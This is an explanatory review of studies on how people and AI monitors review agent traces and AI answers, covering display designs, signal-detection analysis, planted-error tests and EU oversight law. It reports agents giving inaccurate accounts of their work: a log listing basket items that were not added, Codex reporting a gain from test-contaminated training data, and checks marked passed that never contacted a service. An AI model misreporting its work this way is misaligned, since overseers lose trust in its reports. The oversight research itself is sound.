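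The timing of the model's answer also seems to matter. Si's participants judged difficult claims better from passages alone than from passages with a wrong verdict attached, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people who form their own view before seeing a system's recommendation rely on the system less, use it more appropriately and decide more accurately. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, the harm from seeing the model's formula disappeared when people had priced the apartments beforehand.

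Forming an independent view takes time, and people often use the system to save time. At the speeds in Si's experiment, a person would need about four and a quarter hours to check 100 claims with the passages, and an hour and forty minutes with the explanations.

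## What happens when people or other models review an agent's steps?

An agent can leave dozens of screenshots and lines of text after a long task, while a cited answer has only a few sources to check. The agent's mistake may be in any part of that record, or it may be something the agent failed to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch such mistakes by reviewing an agent's outputs alone, so they need to oversee its steps as it works. Current practice falls short of this. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), summarising interviews with 17 developers, describes oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb.

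### Wrong results with the whole trace in view

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the effects of a fuller review in three studies of Magentic-UI, the interface that displays a web-browsing agent's plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had only 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plans, take over its browser or start again, so a wrong result was a failure of the person and the agent together. The table counts the attempts that finished.

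| Task | Finished attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

When a participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the basket. The participant read the log and believed it, but the basket in the browser held only two. The interface displayed both the agent's account in the log and the actual basket in the browser.

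In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right figure. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three disagreed about whether the right figure was the average, the highest or the weekend price.

The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents have their own prices. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. For a children's museum in the same city, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in the state. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website requires residents to tick a box. The agent seems to have taken whichever path needed fewer clicks. A list of its actions doesn't include the box it left unticked,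 so reviewers have to think of that possibility themselves.

Some participants had doubts but didn't pursue them. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed off. This saves time, but it can miss an estimated ticket price because the total still looks normal.

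### Three ways to shorten the trace

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays for a second study. Eight of its 12 participants had also taken part in the first.

The flowchart display shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display describes the answer and how the agent reached it in a few sentences, with underlined phrases that open the matching screenshots. The specification display lists the requirements that must hold for the answer to be right, each ticked or unticked, and then the assumptions the agent made. It largely ignores the order of the steps. For example, one requirement for finding the price of a Friday train ticket is that the agent searched for Fridays, and one assumption when a family wants museum passes is that they won't bring guests.

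Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also reply that they had too little information. Each display had its own three tasks, two answered incorrectly and one correctly.

| Display | Wrong answers judged rightly | Correct answers judged rightly | Minutes per wrong answer | Minutes per task overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 | 6.5 |
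| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 | 8.7 |

The first column is based on 23 judgements per display, of which 15 were correct with the specification and 9 with the flowchart. Part of that gap may come from the tasks, because each task appeared with only one display and some errors are easier to spot than others. The scoring also differed between displays, since "Too little information" counted as a correct reply to both wrong answers in the citation display but to only one of the two in each of the others. People also spent longest with the specification, and the extra time may have helped them as much as the design did.

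Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they would have followed a similar process themselves. A flowchart encourages people to judge the process this way because it shows the sequence of steps clearly but not how well the agent carried out each one. An agent that goes to the right website and compares the right prices appears to have followed a sensible process even if it copied one of the prices wrongly.

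Other participants accepted wrong answers because the display contained evidence for each point they could think of. Several did not open every screenshot when a point had more than one.

Hiding the agent's steps altogether wouldn't solve this, since they also helped people find errors. One task asked for hikes in Yellowstone that people with children had recommended, and a participant caught the agent's mistake by noticing that it had never checked whether the reviewers had children. Some people felt lost with the specification and went back to the full trace. They did this eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display. The whole group ranked the full Magentic-UI trace last by preference, but the eight participants who ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first on average.

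### Faster and more confident, but not more accurate

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant text and highlighted the matching part of a screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

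Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this display and four with a copy of the ordinary interface. The agent now ran on GPT-5, and half of its answers were wrong. In one task, it calculated that a group would save $195 with annual passes to a Philadelphia museum, when the right figure was $265.

Participants judged 72.9% of the answers correctly with the ordinary interface and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgements in 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the two extra right judgements came from rejecting fewer correct answers with the new one.

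Participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the old one. Those who missed an error were more confident in their mistaken judgement with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old one.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A value of around 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

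| Outcome | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken to catch an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for confidence barely excludes zero, and the other intervals include it. The study is therefore too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy or to establish that people worked faster.

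The green ticks may explain some of the added confidence. The researchers wrote the lists by hand, following the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it in its trace. The new display could therefore present the agent's mistakes more convincingly.

People also tended to check whatever was easy to check. Most checked the arithmetic, and some compared the text with the screenshots, but the error was elsewhere. One participant said they could verify particular facts but couldn't tell whether the agent's search was complete.

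Participants could use the web, and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden a real difference between the displays. Participants may also have caught more errors than they would in everyday life, since several said they wouldn't normally go to such trouble, especially when little was at stake.

### Checks that miss the defect

A programmer who reviews an agent's code can run it, which gives them evidence the agent didn't write. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well people use that ability. They had 36 people write six short Python functions with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly broken in two. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks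 didn't guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to add up each gym member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge does not reveal this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund reveals it, because the total should be zero.

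Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the automatic checks. They examined a risk specific to the task in 40 cases, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two other defects without a targeted test. Most of the failures therefore came from checks that were too general, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five cases, though, participants had evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

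The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 cases, but only one of 12 fixed an error that merged two gym classes when one began exactly as the other ended. Participants' average confidence was above 4 for both tasks.

People who rated themselves as advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit the earlier evidence that people need to know the subject to catch a model's errors. This matters for coding agents because they let beginners produce code that they couldn't have written and may not be able to check.

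Participants spent nearly 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and six minutes on tasks where they missed it, although the longer time includes the repair. When they fixed the defect, they also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. A company that measured oversight by clicks and keystrokes could mistake careful reading for inattention. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish successful reviews from failed ones.

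Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost a point more thorough for the defect they fixed.

Participants did better in the second half of the session (51%, up from 28%), after seeing the results of their first three solutions. One said the results made them suspect a trap. Programmers at work rarely get feedback this quickly, and they don't know that someone has planted errors for them to find.

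A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after visibly broken code, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is more a reason to run a larger experiment than a result to rely on.

### Can a model read the trace instead?

A second model can read a long trace quickly, and organisations increasingly use one model to review another's work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how the trace affects such a reviewer, which it calls an overseer.

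Each of their 19 tasks asks for a restaurant that meets several requirements, for example a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The overseer sees the candidate restaurants, excerpts from real customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation, and accepts or rejects the recommendation. The recommended restaurant either meets every requirement or fails exactly one. When it fails one, the excerpts always include a review that shows the failure. For example, a customer of a restaurant that is too expensive complains about an "$80 substandard meal for two".

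The researchers kept all of this fixed and varied the trace. Overseers' prompts had no trace, a four-step summary, or a detailed walk through every requirement. The fullest version also included a claim that the assistant had gone back and verified one requirement. Whenever the recommendation was wrong, that was the broken requirement. The researchers produced these traces from a template, so they tested how an overseer reacts to claims of careful work, not to a log of real work.

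In half of the runs, each review had a label naming its restaurant. The other half had no labels, so the overseer could read a review's comments about price or service but couldn't see which restaurant it described. Five models judged every combination three times, which produced 4,551 usable verdicts.

The overseers rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every trace level, and in 98% of these rejections they named the requirement that the restaurant failed. They used the evidence they were shown despite false claims of verification. But fuller traces made three of the models reject more of the correct recommendations, as the table shows.

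| Overseer | No labels, no trace | No labels, fullest trace | Labels, no trace | Labels, fullest trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two overseers were Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, frontier models that Anthropic has since superseded. Without labels, the false rejection rate rose only from 22% to 30% for Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Opus 4.7, which could be due to chance.

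In about 60% of the false rejections without labels, the overseer's stated reason was that the restaurant a review described couldn't be identified, which was true. The overseers also had to accept or reject, whereas people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study could answer that they had too little information. So the 96% partly reflects how a model behaves when it has to choose without enough information.

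Labels eliminated this complaint, but false rejections still rose with the fuller traces. In about half of the remaining cases, the overseer treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one the restaurant failed. Presenting everything in a trace as verified may draw attention to how little of it the overseer can confirm.

Length alone doesn't seem to be the cause. Most of the increase came between the four-step summary and the detailed version, and the longest trace didn't add to it.

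The worst overseer, Qwen3-Next-80B, was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one (averaging 94.4 and 94.9 on a scale from 0 to 100), so its confidence was no help in spotting its mistakes. Gemma's average confidence was 91 when it rightly accepted a recommendation but 76 when it wrongly rejected one, so a person could have used it to pick out doubtful rejections.

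### Telling skill from suspicion

A reviewer that rejects more errors may be better at recognising them, or it may just reject more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, distinguishes between these explanations. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, for example, uses it to analyse how imagining something affects people's readiness to report seeing it.

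Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well a reviewer distinguishes wrong work from correct work. The criterion, c, measures how readily it rejects work of either kind. If H is the share of wrong recommendations that an overseer rejects, and F is the share of correct ones that it rejects, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. If d′ is 0, the overseer rejects wrong and correct work equally often. A negative c means the overseer leans towards rejecting.

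Qwen3-Next-80B judged 57 wrong recommendations and 57 correct ones at each trace level without labels (19 tasks, three times each). With no trace, it rejected 33 of the correct ones, and its published criterion implies that it rejected all 57 of the wrong ones. A rate of 100% has no finite z. Chen and colleagues therefore use a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of cases. This makes H = 57.5/58 = 0.991 and F = 33.5/58 = 0.578, so

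d′ = 2.38 − 0.20 ≈ 2.2

c = −½ × (2.38 + 0.20) = −1.29

With the fullest trace, the model rejected 55 of the correct recommendations. F rises to 55.5/58 = 0.957, and

d′ = 2.38 − 1.72 ≈ 0.7

c = −½ × (2.38 + 1.72) = −2.05

Both values of the criterion (c) match the published ones. But sensitivity (d′) falls by more than two thirds, whereas Chen and colleagues conclude that fuller traces shift the criterion and do not change sensitivity.

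The data can't show which is right, because the model caught all 57 errors. With a perfect hit rate, the 2.38 depends only on the correction and the number of cases. If the model had caught 570 errors out of 570, the same formula would have given 3.1. To keep its sensitivity at 2.2 while rejecting 96% of correct recommendations, the model could miss only about one error in 20,000, and 57 cases are too few to show whether it does.

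The combined figures for all five overseers have the same weakness. Without labels, their d′ rises slightly, from 2.42 with no trace to 2.68 with the fullest trace, but only because they missed about four of 285 errors with no trace and none with the fullest. If they had still missed four, d′ would have fallen to about 1.9. Chen and colleagues would need harder-to-find errors to measure whether traces affect sensitivity.

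This hardly matters to someone relying on Qwen3-Next-80B, because the model's verdict carries almost no information if it rejects every wrong recommendation and 55 of 57 correct ones. Its stated reasons might still help.

Chen and colleagues also calculated the effect of the extra suspicion. Suppose the overseers judge 1,000 unlabelled recommendations, half of them wrong. At the average rates, they miss 7 errors and wrongly reject 195 correct recommendations without a trace. With a detailed trace, they miss no errors but wrongly reject 300 correct recommendations. The trace therefore prevents 7 missed errors but adds 105 false rejections, each of which sends correct work back to the people the overseer was supposed to relieve. It is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false rejection.

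These findings don't establish that traces make people too trusting and models too suspicious. No people judged these restaurant recommendations, and the overseers never had to look for an error that the evidence didn't plainly show.

### Pointing people to the choices that matter

A model that reads the trace could pick out the few choices a person ought to look at and link each one to its evidence, instead of giving a verdict. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests this for software work in three parts of 100 examples each.

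In SpecGAP, the researchers delete requirements from a document describing a program. The monitor has to find where the code decides something the document no longer covers, such as how to score unanswered questions. In SilentSwap, they change five of a program's documented behaviours in ways its existing tests don't catch, and the monitor has to find the changes.

FeedbackTrace comes closest to testing the review of an agent's steps. It uses real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. A monitor is given only the part of the session before the objection and has to identify the decision the user should have had a chance to confirm. In one session, the agent's clean-up routine risked deleting data the user wanted to keep.

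The sessions average about 54,000 tokens. Eight recent models that read the unmodified sessions each cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34–55% of them. Longer sessions were harder. Across three of the models, the average fell from 67% for the shortest third of sessions to 42% for the longest third.

Sun and colleagues then reorganised the material using the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, groups each request with the actions and responses that followed it and links every item to its place in the original session, so the groups are still records of the session. The range rose to 37–61%. The monitors ran with their reasoning switched off or set low, so they could probably do better with more reasoning.

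Monitors can fail even when they have the relevant evidence. The researchers examined three models' failures on FeedbackTrace and found that this evidence had been in the monitor's input every time. Chen's overseers almost never missed an error when the evidence was in view, but they only had to check a short list of requirements against a handful of reviews. A FeedbackTrace monitor has to work out which of the agent's many choices the user would care about.

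A monitor can also waste people's attention by flagging choices that don't need it. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that didn't. The table shows how often each model raised an alert. The last column gives d′ for these rates, which are far enough from 100% for the formula to work.

| Monitor and input | Alerts when warranted | Alerts when not warranted | d′ |
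|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, original session | 90% | 88% | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reorganised | 94% | 84% | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3, original session | 50% | 40% | 0.3 |
| Kimi K3, reorganised | 58% | 30% | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3, original session | 46% | 36% | 0.3 |
| GLM-5.3, reorganised | 54% | 16% | 1.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna has the best result in the second column, but it raised an alert about nearly every session. GLM-5.3 with the reorganised input distinguished the two kinds of session best, though it still missed almost half of the decisions worth raising. All three did better on SilentSwap, where the document describes what the program should do. On that test, GLM-5.3 with the reorganised input raised an alert for 76% of the altered programs and 12% of the others.

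Sun and colleagues also built the method into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran five research tasks with and without it. In one task, Codex compared several versions of a classifier. The highest-scoring version got 90 of 120 test cases right, compared with 86 for the original, but eight of its training examples were slightly altered copies of test cases. Codex delivered this version and reported an improvement when it worked without the review, but with the review it traced the examples to their source, told the user and kept the original.

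In another task, Codex reported that a connection to an outside service had passed its checks. The review found that the checks had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. A final report can easily hide choices like these. But each comparison used a single run on a problem the researchers had chosen, so the five cases illustrate the method without showing how often it works.

Nobody has tested whether people catch more of an agent's errors with such a monitor. The closest evidence is the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which people wrote the list of requirements and assumptions by hand and linked each item to the trace. Participants still accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers.

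## How can a display be designed and tested so that oversight improves?

In experiments, overreliance has fallen when people had to think about a question before they could accept the AI's answer. It has also fallen when the display made an answer much quicker to check than to work out. Neither approach works everywhere, so an organisation has to test its own display.

### Thinking before accepting

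A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts people before they can accept a recommendation automatically. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave them advice that was correct for three quarters of the meals.

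The ordinary designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs asked people to decide first and then let them revise, hid the advice until people clicked a button, or made them wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
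| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

With forcing, people made the right pick more than three times as often when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Forcing made no real difference to the share of right picks across all meals. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the totals imply that forcing lowered the share of right picks on the others from roughly 72% to 67%. People seem to have rejected more of the AI's advice, both good and bad.

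These figures combine the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

People found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Participants who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use it often, did worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses the display its users like best could easily choose one that is bad for oversight.

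Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. The three forcing designs it tested did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the most likely to accept an answer without checking it.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested exercises meant to make people think critically about an AI's plans. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan's steps. Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group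 did both exercises, and a fourth reviewed the work without either exercise.

People accepted flawed work least often after the questions about assumptions and most often after the what-if exercise. Only the difference between those two groups was statistically significant, so neither exercise was clearly better than plain review. The abstract's statement that the assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is stronger than this result supports.

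A regression in the same paper conflicts with the raw results. It reverses the order of all four groups, so the assumption questions appear to have made people less accurate than plain review, and it makes flawed plans appear easier to judge than sound ones. The paper doesn't discuss the conflict, but the analysis may have swapped right and wrong responses. If so, the regression would favour the assumption questions.

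### Making a check cheaper than the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, not necessarily consciously. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier.

In the first study, 340 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only the AI's choice, and the others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

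The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, but had no detectable effect in those 10 or 25 squares wide. Written directions ("left, left, up, right") helped no more than showing the AI's choice alone. They described the same path, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves.

In a smaller follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version, and it requires software that can detect the mistake, which is easy in a maze. For a cited answer, software can check whether a date appears in the source passage, but it can't determine from the passage alone whether a refund policy is still in force.

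Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in their paper *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. They reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies, looking for cases where a person and an AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in all five comparisons where they judged that the explanation allowed verification. It also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did just as well with just the AI's answer and confidence score.

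The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published. One of their five successes is the experiment by Bowman and colleagues. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed its data and found that participants' own knowledge, which the model lacked, had probably contributed to the good result, so the explanations may account for only part of it.

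Fok and Weld also work out what perfect checking would achieve. Suppose a person can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, and solves the problem alone when it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability *a* and the person with probability *h*, then

accuracy together = a + (1 − a)h

If people checked its answers perfectly, an AI that is right only 10% of the time would still raise an 80% accurate person to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), and one that is right 90% of the time would raise the same person to 98%. Real gains will be smaller, because people make mistakes when they check, and the questions the AI gets wrong may also be hard for people.

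How much a display can help depends on the question. A user can confirm where Albert Einstein was born by reading one highlighted sentence from a trusted source. But highlighted phrases from a film review aren't enough to confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may change their mind in the last paragraph.

Fok and Weld expect that showing people a path to one exit would not help them check that it is the *nearest* exit, but that showing them paths to all the exits would. An agent that claims to have found the cheapest train ticket raises the same problem. A screenshot of the ticket confirms its price, but the user also needs to see the tickets the agent rejected to check that it is the cheapest.

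Fok and Weld think it matters little for a single decision whether an explanation is faithful, as long as the person can check it. They accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a system or judge how it will handle other cases.

### Changing the reviewer's job

A good display can still fail if its reader has to approve hundreds of actions a day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* therefore lists measures for the organisation as well as the interface. An agent could ask for approval only where a decision needs human judgement, and present related actions together so that the reviewer can compare them. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, and ensure that nobody reviews work they would benefit from approving. They could also have reviewers regularly do the task without AI to maintain the knowledge needed to judge the agent's work.

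The paper also suggests watching for signs of fatigue, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same. It acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff. The list draws on earlier research, but the paper doesn't test any of the measures.

One way to test oversight is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them. The same method can test a display before anyone relies on it.

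### A test with planted errors

A test that covers noticing errors, predicting the system and correcting it could have five steps:

1. Experts collect outputs they know to be correct and plant realistic errors in some of them. Some errors should concern things the trace leaves out, such as a box the agent never ticked.
2. Reviewers judge some outputs with the display and others without it. Chance decides which, and every output appears both ways. Otherwise a display may do well only because its errors are easier to find, a possible problem with the specification display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested.
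3. The researchers count the errors caught and the correct outputs rejected, and record the time taken.
4. Reviewers predict what the system will do on new cases, as in a simulatability test. Some cases should change a fact in a retrieved passage, as value substitution does. The researchers then run the system and compare.
5. Reviewers correct a passage, plan or memory. The researchers rerun the original question, a rephrased version, and a question whose answer shouldn't change.

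The following figures for step 3 are invented. Reviewers judge 200 outputs, of which 40 are wrong and 160 are correct.

| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (of 40) | 16 (40%) | 22 (55%) |
| Correct outputs rejected (of 160) | 16 (10%) | 32 (20%) |

With the display, people catch six more errors but make 16 more false rejections. Ignoring time, the display is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 16/6, or about 2.7, times as much harm as a false rejection. Errors in drug doses would easily meet that threshold, but errors in restaurant recommendations might not.

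Review time can change whether the display is worthwhile. Suppose each false rejection wastes ten minutes and the display adds one minute to each of the 200 reviews. Catching six more errors then takes 360 extra minutes, 160 from added false rejections and 200 from longer reviews. The display is worthwhile only if each missed error would waste at least an hour, six times as long as a false rejection.

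The proportion of wrong outputs matters even more. Researchers plant many errors in a test so that they have enough to measure, but a good system might be wrong only 2% of the time. Of 1,000 outputs, 20 would be wrong and 980 correct. At the same rates, reviewers using the display would catch three more errors but reject 98 more correct outputs, so a missed error would have to be about 33 times as harmful as a false rejection for the display to be worth using. Reviewers might also pay less attention when errors are rare.

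In this example, the display hasn't made reviewers better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. Their sensitivity, d′, is 1.03 without it and 0.97 with it. But their criterion, c, falls from 0.77 to 0.36, meaning they reject work more readily. The organisation might get the same result by telling reviewers to be stricter. Testing a third group with that instruction and no display would show whether the display adds anything.

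Even the six extra catches could be due to chance. If the judgements are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gain runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 37. The researchers would need around 170 judgements of wrong outputs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. They would need more if only a few people did the judging, because one person's judgements tend to be similar.

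For step 4, *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes a test suited to an agent's decisions. Each recorded decision includes what would have changed it. In one example, a model recommends a login method for a mobile app and notes that it would choose another if the app had to be able to cut off a user's access immediately. Someone who has only this record predicts how that requirement would affect the recommendation, and how an irrelevant change, such as a new colour scheme, would affect it. To check the predictions, the same model is then given the original instructions with and without each change.

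If the recommendation doesn't respond as the record implies, the decision may not have depended on the stated reason. Missing context or random variation could also explain this, so the model has to run several times. Lumbroso has not yet reported results from the test.

Planted errors can remain useful after release. If reviewers start to miss them, the organisation has direct evidence that oversight has weakened and can give the reviewers a break or retrain them. It must remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

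### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging, transparency and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't require this kind of test. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The rules would normally cover an assistant that ranks job applicants but not one that handles a shop's refunds.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace how it has operated and identify risks. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough that the deployer, the organisation using it, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider, usually the developer, must also supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limitations.

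Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and can't do and to monitor it for problems. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

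These articles don't set a minimum number of errors that a reviewer should catch. A retrieval log could help a provider meet Article 12 without showing which passage influenced an answer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer has recognised automation bias.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since the students in Skitka's study missed just as many unannounced events after learning about automation errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an employer that gives recruiters 30 seconds per applicant can make even a well-designed display ineffective.

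The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

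Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. A rule may let a government agency use a questionable algorithm as long as a person can overrule it. If people can't reliably do that, the rule makes the algorithm look acceptable without making it safer, and the agency can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

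Having a person make each decision doesn't guarantee effective oversight, as Virginia's courts show. Judges there received a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent crimes, with a recommendation of alternative punishment for those at low risk. Lumbroso cites Stevenson and Doleac (2024), who found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those of white defendants with the same score. The judges decided every case but didn't have to record why they followed or ignored the recommendation. The study doesn't establish that introducing the score widened the gap.

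Green would shift the main responsibility from the individual reviewer to institutions. According to a summary in *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an institution would have to justify and evaluate the system, and the public would have a democratic say in whether to approve it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also warns about nominal oversight but gives a reason to keep people involved. Nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, so testing and approval before release can't rule out every failure, and someone still has to be able to intervene while the agent works. The paper recommends giving that person better conditions for the job.

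Lumbroso proposes requiring a reason for every consequential choice, in a form that someone else can test. Such reasons would have made the Virginia judges' individual decisions easier to examine, though Lumbroso accepts that people can also use written reasons to justify a decision after the fact.

Green's objection is strongest where nobody has measured whether the oversight works. How well people catch errors varies with the task, the display and their knowledge, so an agency can't assume its reviewers will succeed or fail. A planted-error test would give the public a specific result to judge. With the display in the invented example, reviewers would still miss 18 of the 40 errors, and the agency would have to explain why that was acceptable.
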